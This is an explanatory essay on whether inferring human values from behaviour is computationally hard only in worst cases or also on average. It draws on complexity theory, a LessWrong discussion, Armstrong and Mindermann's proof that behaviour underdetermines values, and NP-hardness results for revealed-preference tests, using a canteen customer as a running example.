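# Is inferring human values hard on average, or only in contrived cases?

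## What it means to infer values, and what it means for that to be hard

Inferring values means working out what a person wants from a record of what they did and the situation they were in. Economists try to do this when they estimate from shopping records how much buyers care about price, and AI researchers try to do it when they want a machine to learn someone's goals by watching. The task can be stated as a computational problem, with the record as input and the values as output. Computer scientists have proved several versions of this problem intractable, meaning that no fast method gets every case right unless a very widely held conjecture is false. But the proofs rely on specially constructed cases, which may not resemble any actual person. So it remains open whether inferring values is hard for real people and environments or only for contrived ones.

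Suppose a customer buys lunch every day at the same canteen, which sells four meals. An observer who sees only the purchases wants to know what the customer cares about, and considers two candidates. Either the customer is thrifty, or the customer is a gourmet who likes the expensive dishes. Each candidate is a value function, a rule that gives every meal a number for how much the customer wants it.

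To predict what a person will do from their value function, an observer must also assume a planner, the process (rational or not) by which the person turns values and beliefs into actions. In this example, the planner is slightly erratic, and each extra point of value a meal has doubles the chance that the customer picks it.

| Meal | Price in dollars | Value if thrifty | Chance if thrifty | Value if gourmet | Chance if gourmet |
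|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Noodles | 8 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Curry | 12 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Steak | 20 | 0 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/2 |

Over three days the customer buys soup, curry and soup again. A thrifty customer would produce that record with probability 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/32, a gourmet with probability 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/256. Bayes' rule turns these into a verdict on the candidates:

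P(V | record) = P(V) × P(record | V) ÷ Σ P(V′) × P(record | V′)

Here V is the candidate being assessed, P(V) is how likely the observer thought it beforehand, and the sum runs over every candidate V′. If the observer started out undecided, the probability that the customer is thrifty is 8/9, or about 0.89, because the curry favours the gourmet by a factor of two but each soup favours the thrifty customer by a factor of four. If the observer had started out nine-to-one in favour of the gourmet, that probability would be about 0.47.

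Several things can go wrong with this procedure, and they are easy to run together. One is that the record may not determine the answer however long it gets. Imagine a perverse customer who dislikes soup most of all and tends to pick whatever is most disliked. Flip the sign of every value in the thrifty column, flip the planner to match, and the chances in the table come out exactly as before, so no number of lunches can separate the thrifty customer from the perverse one. (There is a general proof that behaviour alone does not determine values.)

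A shortage of data is a milder problem. After three lunches, the chance of error is one in nine, but each further purchase by a thrifty customer multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.8 on average. After twenty typical lunches, those odds are about 185,000 to one.

Inferring values can also be hard because it takes too much computing time. With two candidates, the sum in Bayes' rule has two terms. But if the customer may or may not care about each of a hundred things, such as price, spice, salt or animal welfare, there are 2^100 candidates, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. When complexity theorists ask whether value inference is hard, they are asking how long it takes to compute the answer, even if the record contains it.

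### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

A long list of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. The number of possible routes across a city is astronomical too, but a phone finds the shortest one in a moment. The shortest route to a junction must extend a shortest route to some neighbouring junction, so the program never has to list all the others. The difficulty of a problem depends on whether there is a faster method than checking every candidate, and complexity theory is largely the study of when there isn't one.

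The usual stand-in for "feasible" is polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Going from 50 items to 100 makes a method that takes n³ steps on an input of size n eight times slower, and one that takes 2^n steps about a million billion times slower. The stand-in is rough, because a polynomial method can have constants too large for anyone ever to run it, and an exponential one can be usable on inputs of the size people care about. Still, it matches practical experience well enough that the field is organised around it.

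NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find the answers that quickly. One version of the lunch problem is to decide whether any of the 2^100 value functions gives the customer's record a probability of at least one in a thousand. This version is in NP if the planner is quick to simulate, because anyone can then check a proposed value function by multiplying a few numbers. Finding a value function that qualifies may be harder.

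Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast method for rewriting any instance of A as an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for solving B also gives a fast method for solving A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin independently in 1973 showed that NP-complete problems exist. One of them is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a given logical formula makes the formula true.

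All this bears on feasibility only if P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Khot (2014), in *Hardness of Approximation*, describes that hypothesis as the claim that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithms. Nobody has proved it, but 88% of the 124 researchers who replied to William Gasarch's 2018 poll believed it.

To prove that inferring values is NP-hard, a theorist starts with a problem like satisfiability and turns each formula into a person facing a set of choices. The choices are arranged so that anyone who inferred the person's values would also have solved the formula. The theorem is sound, but because the reduction runs from formulas to people, it doesn't show whether ordinary people's values are hard to infer.

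### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A problem is hard in the worst case if no polynomial-time method solves every instance, so one family of hard instances is enough, even if those instances never arise in practice. A problem is hard on average if no polynomial-time method solves nearly all instances drawn from a stated distribution. Without a distribution, "the average person" or "a typical environment" has no mathematical meaning. The same problem can be easy on average under one distribution and, as far as anyone can tell, hard under another.

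Delivery rounds show how far a problem's worst-case difficulty can be from its difficulty in practice. A courier who must visit twenty addresses and return to the start has about 60 million billion possible rounds. Finding the shortest is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, yet software solves many real instances exactly in reasonable time. This is partly because, with real distances, going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Finding the shortest round is still NP-hard under that restriction, but fast methods can guarantee a round at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. For arbitrary tables of distances, which couriers do not meet, no fast method can guarantee any fixed multiple unless P = NP.

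The hope for value inference is that people are like delivery rounds, but they may not be. Some of the arguments on each side appeared years ago in an informal setting.

### An exchange on LessWrong

LessWrong is a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI. By 3 February 2015, a pseudonymous member, 27chaos, had posted *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* there. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably serves human values. 27chaos, who disclaimed any expertise in complexity theory, had been alarmed by *Approximately Hard* (2011), a Simons Foundation article for general readers about a conjecture by Subhash Khot.

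The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network with k colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour of either end determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one point's colour, following the links to colour the rest, and trying another guess if a contradiction appears. The conjecture says that when the rules conflict slightly, there is some k for which it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies more than 1%.

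If that is right, accepting a rough answer in place of a perfect one often does not help. A comment in the thread gave the example of vertex cover, which is like placing cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera at one end or the other. A simple method is to repeatedly pick a street with no camera at either end and put one at both, which never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. Earlier theorems had shown that no fast method can guarantee better than about 1.3 times the minimum unless P = NP. The unique games conjecture would raise that figure to 2, making this simple method essentially the best possible fast method.

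27chaos argued that matter and energy are limited, so even a very powerful AI could not satisfy human values perfectly and would have to trade some off against others. 27chaos concluded that the AI's task was "essentially isomorphic" to the colouring problem, and probably to a difficult version of it, because human values are numerous, ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. But 27chaos conceded that not every instance of a hard problem is hard, and that heuristics might still help.

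This argument is about satisfying values, not inferring them, and its key step is unproven. An isomorphism would need an explicit translation between the two problems. Even a reduction would have to run from colouring to human values, and nobody in the thread supplied one. Someone replied that a problem that merely feels like colouring may have quite different complexity. But the dispute that followed applies almost unchanged to inference, because it was mostly about which instances occur in the world.

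The commenter with the sharpest reply saw no reason to think that satisfying human values belonged to the hard class, and no compelling support for the conjecture itself. Nor did the commenter see any reason to expect the actual instance to be a worst case, since "nobody is choosing human values adversarially with this problem in mind". Another commenter compared the post to a familiar misuse of Rice's theorem. The theorem implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves in some specified way, but it is still easy to write a particular program that provably halts. By the same reasoning, an observer only needs a method that works for the people who exist, not for every possible mind.

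27chaos accepted that human values were unlikely to be the worst case, but asked how likely they were to be the best case. A commenter called JoshuaZ went further, writing that for most natural NP-complete problems, average cases look about as hard as the worst ones. JoshuaZ added that the evidence for this was mainly empirical and that making the claim precise was an open problem. The critic had the opposite impression, that average instances of many NP-complete problems are tractable. In the critic's view, theorists had shown something closer to a way of generating hard random instances than a proof that typical instances are hard, and real-world problems probably have extra structure to exploit, as delivery rounds do.

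JoshuaZ's generalisation is too strong. One NP-complete problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. If a network has 100 points and a coin toss decides each link, it contains on average about 61,000 groups of four points that are all linked to one another. Any one of these groups makes the colouring impossible, and a program can find one almost immediately. This shortcut disappears when there are far fewer links, so the average difficulty depends on the distribution of instances, which neither side had specified.

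JoshuaZ's narrower observation is better supported. Padding a hard problem with enormous numbers of trivial cases can produce an NP-complete problem whose random instances are mostly easy. But if the number of hard instances grew only polynomially with the size of the input, a table of their answers would be small enough to build into the method, and theorists strongly believe that no NP-complete problem can be solved that way. The hard instances therefore cannot be too scarce, though they may still be a vanishing fraction of the whole.

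The complaint that the conjecture lacked compelling support has weakened since the thread. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) reports that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where a colouring can satisfy nearly half the rules from networks where no colouring can satisfy more than a tiny fraction. The full conjecture has "nearly all" in place of "nearly half". But even the full conjecture would concern only worst cases. It limits fast methods that must come close on every instance, whereas average-case hardness limits fast methods that may fail on a few. JoshuaZ suggested that the conjecture, together with others, makes average-case hardness likely, but no general theorem establishes this.

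Because no adversary designed human values, we shouldn't presume that inferring them is a worst case. It could still be hard, because random processes can also produce hard instances, and cryptographers rely on this when they generate keys at random. Another commenter argued from physics that real interactions are local, so real networks have few links per point and plenty of structure. That doesn't show that the problem is easy either. The reply was that chip design and compiler design are full of problems with local rules, and that hard instances do arise there in practice.

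According to one further comment, hardness might not be bad news. If computing what people want is infeasible, a superintelligent AI cannot do it either, and should be correspondingly poor at manipulating them. On this view, it would be strange and unlucky if people were easy to manipulate but it was infeasible to write down constraints they would be happy with in retrospect. This is reassuring only if predicting people and knowing their values are the same computation, which they are not in the canteen example. A cashier who has noticed that the customer buys soup about half the time can forecast tomorrow's lunch as well as anyone, and can put the soup where it will sell, without knowing whether the customer is thrifty or perverse.

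## Three tasks: predicting a person, explaining the behaviour, recovering the values

A canteen cashier can predict what a customer will order for lunch tomorrow without knowing what the customer wants, so predicting people and inferring their values must be different problems. Finding a compact explanation of the customer's behaviour is a third problem. Comparing the three requires a model of how the records of behaviour are produced.

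Let D be a random process that generates people in situations. Each run produces a pair (v, p), where v is a value function and p is a planner, and a pair (e, b), where e is the environment (the menu, the prices, what each choice leads to) and b is the behaviour that results when p applies v in e. An observer sees only e and b. In the canteen example, thrifty or gourmet values are chosen by a coin toss, the slightly erratic planner and the four meals are always the same, and the planner runs for three days. D represents "the people and environments that actually occur", so any claim about average difficulty is a claim about the records that D produces. Posing all three tasks on one model combines ideas from cryptography, learning theory and decision theory, and is not a published framework.

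The prediction task is to state the odds of the person's next acts, given e and b. An answer succeeds if its statistical distance from the true odds under D is at most ε. Statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. After lunches of soup, curry and soup, there is an 8/9 chance the customer is thrifty, so the true odds for the next lunch are 33/72 for soup, 17/72 for noodles, 10/72 for curry and 12/72 for steak. A cashier who assumes the customer is thrifty would say 36/72, 18/72, 9/72 and 9/72. The distance is 4/72, or about 0.06, so the cashier's answer succeeds if ε is 0.1.

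In the explanation task, the observer must give an account of a value function and a planner that together reproduce b. The account may be at most σ times as long as the shortest one that works. An erratic planner doesn't determine the behaviour exactly, so the length has to include corrections. Each act adds log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability of that act under the account. Suppose a thrifty customer buys 400 lunches in typical proportions. A plain list of them takes 800 bits. If the thrifty values and the planner take 20 bits, the thrifty account takes about 720 bits including corrections, and the gourmet account about 1,070. The perverse account, with values and planner both flipped, takes only a few bits more than the thrifty one. If 720 bits is about the minimum and σ is 1.05, the thrifty and perverse accounts succeed, while the plain list and the gourmet account are too long.

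The recovery task is to output values v′ that are safe to act on. If a is the best act according to v, and a′ the best according to v′, the loss is v(a) − v(a′), and it must be at most ε. v′ need not match v exactly. A function that gives soup 10 and everything else 0 is badly wrong about the thrifty customer, but a helper who acts on it buys soup, so the loss is zero. If the helper acts on the gourmet values instead, it buys steak and the loss is 2. But if the soup sells out, the function that values only soup gives noodles and steak the same value. The criterion therefore has to specify the environments in which the helper will act.

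Scoring recovery by the share of outcomes that v′ values correctly can give a high score to a value function that leads to the worst outcome when maximised. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller sets two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. A learned value function that matches the first three numbers but gives the crash 1.0 is right about three outcomes in four, but a controller that maximises it crashes the trains. The paper proves that if people regard some outcomes as better than others but none as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong outcome will pass some value function that leads to the worst outcome when maximised. The proof doesn't show that real learning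 methods make errors of this kind.

### Which answers an observer can check

If the planner runs quickly, the question "is there an account of at most k bits?" is in NP, because we can check a proposed account quickly by running it and counting its bits. Checking that no shorter account exists may be much harder. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies a similar search. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task, with a reward rule for each stage, and one aim is to find the smallest machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Earlier work on an easier version translated the search into a satisfiability problem and used a solver to find the answer. This shows that the search is no harder than satisfiability, but it doesn't show that the search is equally hard.

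Short explanations also tend to predict well. Suppose the planner is deterministic and the days are independent draws. An account that is wrong on more than 5% of days fits n days in a row with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ accounts of 100 bits, so after 1,500 days the chance that any account this inaccurate still fits is below 1%. But good predictions don't require a short explanation, since they may come from a huge table or a neural network from which nobody can read off any values.

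A recovered value function can fit the record and still be wrong, because no test of the record can distinguish thrifty values from perverse ones. A helper who acts on the perverse values will buy curry or steak, and if the customer is actually thrifty, the loss is 2. Asking the customer doesn't automatically settle the question, because the answer is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse customer would give a misleading answer.

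### Any behaviour fits any values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives the general proof. The proof assumes the observer already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible state, so there is nothing left to predict. A planner p is any function that turns a value function R into a policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

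Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every value function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some value function. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any value function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could never have produced the behaviour.

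Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper who doesn't know a person's values. Whatever the helper does, some value function makes the loss at least half the largest possible. Suppose a helper has to choose between two meals for a stranger, who might value each meal anywhere from −1 to 1. Always choosing the same meal risks a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, the lowest limit any strategy can guarantee.

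Adding beliefs doesn't narrow the possible interpretations. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) allow an interpreter to attribute to a system both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. In general, a system has many.

A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for a planner that is a softened version of perfect rationality. The same behaviour results from a reward r and from any reward of the form

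r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the current state, a the act, s′ the next state, β the discount on the future, and h any bounded function of the state. The extra terms work like a deposit that the person receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it, so they don't change how plans rank. A helper who acts in the same environment therefore does just as well if it confuses r with r′. But the formula depends on where each act leads, and if that changes, the best plan under r may differ from the best plan under r′.

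Analysts can also replace one assumption with another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, who gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The analyst can treat those rewards as known, which makes it easier to infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Scientists routinely face theorems of this kind, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually respond by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this does not work here. They measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

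Suppose a customer buys soup from Monday to Thursday and steak on Friday. A sensible reading might be that the customer wants to save money but gives in to temptation on Fridays. The table compares this reading with its negation and with the three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. All five fit the behaviour perfectly.

| Account | Values | Planner | What a helper acting on the values buys |
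|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The cheaper the better | Picks the best meal, but gives in to steak on Fridays | Soup every day |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Soup until Thursday, steak on Friday, whatever the values | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for the meal the policy dictates that day, 0 for the rest | Picks the highest value | Exactly what the customer buys |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the meal the policy dictates that day, 0 for the rest | Picks the lowest value | Anything except what the customer buys |
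| Sensible, negated | The dearer the better | Flips the sign of the values, then acts like the sensible planner | Steak every day |

The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. First, no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because running the planner on the values outputs π. Second, each degenerate pair is a program for π plus a few lines, such as "ignore the values" or "give 1 to whatever π does". All three are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length, provided that the programming language can express those few lines briefly. The negated pair is at most slightly longer than the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

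More data cannot help the observer choose among these five accounts. They will always predict the same lunches, so their relative odds stay where the observer set them at the start. Data could separate the thrifty customer from the gourmet because each lunch was more likely under one of those hypotheses than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that a sensible pair has to encode how far each decision falls short of being rational. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can shift what that person will pay. A full account of this bias, called anchoring, would have to include why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures, and even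 within one person. These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is complicated, but weaker reasons to think it is more complicated than the policy itself, which comes from the same messy brain. If brains compute values and then plan, the sensible pair might even be the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate and negated pairs would still be only a few bits longer, so the main result does not depend on the conjecture.

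Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. The observer still lacks the right division of the policy into a planner and a reward, and a helper acts only on the reward. The argument is therefore compatible with the success of simplicity in physics, even though physicists could also write the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and leave the laws empty.

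Penalising a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy does. In the greedy pair, the planner can avoid the slow step of evaluating every possible meal if it can read the program that computes the values, because it can then recognise the pattern and run the policy directly.

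### Normative assumptions

Recovering values requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. *Normative assumptions* gives the example that people are right when they say they regret something. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) adds the assumptions that people are at least weakly rational and that anchoring is a bias rather than a preference.

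Seeing inside a person's head doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and calls. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confident manner that he will win. Someone could tell which from her program, but only if they knew which variable stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner. A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* made a similar point about a chess program that minimises its score, on a machine that stores positive numbers as negative ones. It activates the same wires as an ordinary program that maximises its score on an ordinary machine.

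People understand one another well enough in daily life because they make much the same assumptions about each other. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives the example of programmers who train a filter to remove clickbait, which is roughly what people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. This definition refers to preferences, so the programmers have to rely on their own sense of what users want when they label examples. *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes extracting the assumptions that people already make about each other and giving them to the machine, which could then apply them to anyone.

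In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain the rest of the information it needs. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Anchoring, for instance, is a bias that is formally very close to a taste. The algorithm then goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples.

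Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a more systematic assumption, resource rationality, on which people make good use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. They write that this assumption "may avoid" the problem that simplicity cannot solve. It would exclude the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, which don't use those limited resources sensibly. It does not exclude the greedy pair, in which the customer is perfectly rational and values doing what the policy dictates. An observer could exclude that pair too by requiring the values to be much shorter to describe than the behaviour they explain. But the Friday steak would remain a problem, because "saves money and lapses on Fridays" and "saves money and enjoys a treat on Fridays" are both short and sensible, yet imply opposite instructions for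 a helper on Friday.

Other recent work also relies on assumptions about the planner. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) points out that people value many things as means to other things. Someone who gets a flu vaccination presumably values not having flu, and it is safe to infer that a stranger would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, even if nobody has seen them encounter one. We can therefore infer many unknown values from a few known ones, provided that the person reasons sensibly from ends to means.

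*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the exact assumption about the person. If the observer knows only that the person is learning to act well, in the sense that their average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero, then in general the observer can learn only the person's favourite act in each state. If the person instead chooses each act with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, as the erratic canteen customer does up to a scaling factor, the observer can estimate the whole value function with a bounded error. Similarly, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates the strength of people's biases from their behaviour, given the form of the planner.

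An observer who can intervene may learn more. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trial which of several options succeeds most often. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 40% and 60% of the time then seem to succeed 70% and 80% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is. With confirmation bias, however, the user dismisses more failures the more confident they already are. If the user starts out confident enough, an observer can tell them from an unbiased user, with as small an error as desired, by forcing a long run of failures on one option, because the unbiased user gives up on that option while the biased one sticks with it.

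This is consistent with the earlier theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the user's complete policy, which already includes how the user would react to forced failures. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user is one of two specified kinds of learner. It can fail for simpler biases. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will respond to forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

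### Goal inference with unlimited computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion less formally. He considered even what he called the easy goal inference problem wide open. In this problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

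Christiano argues that a machine can match a human expert by copying the expert, but to do better it needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes. Its model of error therefore determines everything it will do differently from the expert. Standard models of error treat people as rational agents with some random noise added, but Christiano argues that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full. A machine also cannot learn this description in the usual way, by improving its predictions, because a perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces the mistakes along with everything else.

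He grants that the approach works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is nearly right. He thinks it probably fails for tasks such as designing a city.

Computing time matters for recovering values only once we have defined what counts as a mistake. In the model at the start of this section, D determines this by fixing how often each combination of values and planner occurs. If only one customer in a million is perverse, repeatedly choosing soup is strong evidence of thrift. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply Bayes' rule and act on the result, but one with an ordinary computer might be unable to finish the calculation.

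## Preference inference problems proved hard in the worst case

Well before AI researchers did, economists ran into calculations like these that were too long to finish. Since the 1960s they have tested whether a shopper's purchases fit any stable preferences, without first guessing what those preferences are. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, economists infer that the shopper prefers the one bought, and they call this a revealed preference. Suppose a canteen customer buys soup and curry over four weeks in which the prices change. The last four columns of the table show what each week's basket would have cost at that row's prices.

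| Week | Soup price | Curry price | Basket bought | Week 1's basket | Week 2's basket | Week 3's basket | Week 4's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 soup, 4 curries | $9 | $6 | $8 | $10 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 soups, 1 curry | $6 | $9 | $7 | $11 |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | 2 soups, 3 curries | $13 | $7 | $11 | $13 |
| 4 | $1 | $1 | 4 soups, 3 curries | $5 | $5 | $5 | $7 |

In week 1 the customer paid $9 when week 2's basket would have cost $6, which reveals a preference for week 1's basket. In week 2 the customer paid $9 when week 1's basket would have cost $6, which reveals the opposite preference. No value function can rank each basket above the other, so a customer who never errs could not have made both purchases. The purchases in weeks 2 and 3 are inconsistent in the same way.

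A program can find such contradictions by drawing an arrow from each purchase to every basket the customer could have afforded instead, then checking whether any arrows form a circle. If none do, some value function fits every purchase. The test is fast. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues report in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that its running time grows as the square of the number of purchases, or as roughly the power 2.4 in a version that lets the customer be indifferent between baskets.

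### Finding the mistakes in a shopping record

A record may fail the test only because of a few slips, so economists also measure how badly it fails. One measure, the Houtman-Maks index, is the size of the largest set of purchases that contains no contradiction. In the example, the index is three, because dropping week 2 leaves purchases consistent with a customer who likes week 4's basket best, then week 1's, then week 3's. Dropping any other single week leaves a contradiction. Computing the index is a version of the explanation task in which the discarded purchases are the corrections.

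Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, gave a procedure that finds every consistent set of purchases that would become inconsistent if any other purchase were added. There can be exponentially many of these sets, and economists who used the index, which is the size of the largest consistent set, complained that it took a lot of computing even on moderately large records. Cherchye and colleagues explain this difficulty by proving that computing the index is NP-hard. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a consistent set that is even a fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of the size of the largest.

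The proof starts from an older NP-hard problem, which amounts to inviting as many guests as possible to a dinner without inviting any two who have quarrelled. Say the possible guests are Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, and Ben has quarrelled with both Ana and Chloe. The proof gives each guest a dish and a day on which the customer buys one portion of that dish for $10. On Ana's day, Ben's dish costs $9 because he has quarrelled with her, while Chloe's and Dev's dishes cost $11. Prices on the other days follow the same rule.

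| Day | Customer buys | Soup (Ana) | Noodles (Ben) | Curry (Chloe) | Steak (Dev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Soup | $10 | $9 | $11 | $11 |
| Ben's | Noodles | $9 | $10 | $9 | $11 |
| Chloe's | Curry | $11 | $9 | $10 | $11 |
| Dev's | Steak | $11 | $11 | $11 | $10 |

Ana and Ben have quarrelled, so their purchases contradict each other: on Ana's day the customer bought soup when noodles were cheaper, and on Ben's day the customer bought noodles when soup was cheaper. Ana and Dev have not quarrelled, so steak was too expensive on Ana's day and soup was too expensive on Dev's, and we can't tell from these two purchases which dish the customer prefers. A set of purchases is therefore consistent exactly when no two of the matching guests have quarrelled. A method that found the largest consistent set would also find the longest guest list, here Ana, Chloe and Dev. Because the sizes match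 exactly, a guaranteed approximation for purchases would give one for guest lists, which earlier theorems rule out unless P = NP. Cherchye and colleagues use more extreme prices so that the same construction also covers a second index.

These prices are not outlandish, and the problem can be hard even with fewer dishes than days. Computing the index is NP-hard with three goods, though a polynomial-time method exists for two. The hard instances are odd because of the customer's choices. Suppose that 40 of a customer's 400 purchases were mistakes, and that every contradiction is between two purchases. An observer can repeatedly pick a contradictory pair and discard both, just as the simple method for placing cameras puts one at each end of a street. Each pair contains at least one mistake, so the observer discards at most 80 purchases and keeps at least 320, when the best possible answer is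 360. Only when about half the purchases are mistakes does this method no longer guarantee that the observer keeps any, and such a customer may not have preferences to find. The guarantee is weaker if contradictions run through long circles of purchases, and finding all 360 could still be slow in theory, but economists compute the exact index on data from laboratory experiments within seconds.

Other measures of inconsistency are easy to compute. To calculate Afriat's index, we count an alternative basket as affordable only if it would have cost less than some fraction of what the customer spent, and lower that fraction until the contradictions vanish. In the four-week example, they vanish at two-thirds. Cherchye and colleagues show how to find the fraction in polynomial time, essentially because it must be one of the cost ratios in the table. But the index is a single figure for the whole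 record, so it doesn't identify week 2 as the mistake, which an observer needs to know to infer values from the other weeks.

### Counting the motives behind a set of choices

An odd purchase may also express a second motive. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains inconsistent choices by several rankings of the options, so that each choice is the best one available according to at least one ranking. On this account, the customer who buys steak only on Fridays has two rankings, whereas the Houtman-Maks index counts the steak as a mistake. The observer has to decide whether the steak is a treat or a mistake before choosing between the two methods.

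An observer can explain any record of choices by adding a new ranking for every choice, so the problem is to use as few rankings as possible. Given a list of menus, the choice from each menu and a number K, the decision problem is whether K rankings can account for all the choices. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that this decision problem is NP-complete.

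The dinner guests can illustrate this proof too. Suppose they all come and must sit at as few tables as possible, with no quarrels at any table. Each guest gets a menu containing that guest's dish, the dishes of everyone the guest has quarrelled with, and a filler dish that keeps the menus distinct. The customer always picks the guest's own dish. Leaving out the fillers, Ana's menu offers soup and noodles, and the customer takes soup. Ben's offers noodles, soup and curry, and the customer takes noodles. No single ranking explains both choices. But one ranking can explain the choices for a whole table of guests who get along, by putting all their dishes at the top. The smallest number of rankings needed therefore equals the smallest number of tables, which is two here, with Ben sitting alone.

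Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that deciding whether two rankings are enough to explain a person's choices is NP-complete. It is easy to tell whether two tables are enough to separate guests who have quarrelled, because seating one guest determines where everyone they have quarrelled with must sit, and so on. This method doesn't work for rankings, because choices from three or more menus can conflict even when no two of them do. So the difficulty doesn't depend on assuming that a person has dozens of separate motives.

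Apesteguia and Ballester also looked for what makes the problem hard. If one ranking explains everything and the observer has seen a choice from every possible menu, the observer can easily find the ranking by noting what the person picks from the full menu, removing it, noting what they pick from the rest, and continuing. If the choices are arbitrary but the observer has still seen every menu, trying all possible combinations of rankings takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Nobody knows a method that fast for any NP-complete problem. The method counts as fast partly because its running time is measured relative to the size of the input, which is already large, since twenty dishes make about a million menus.

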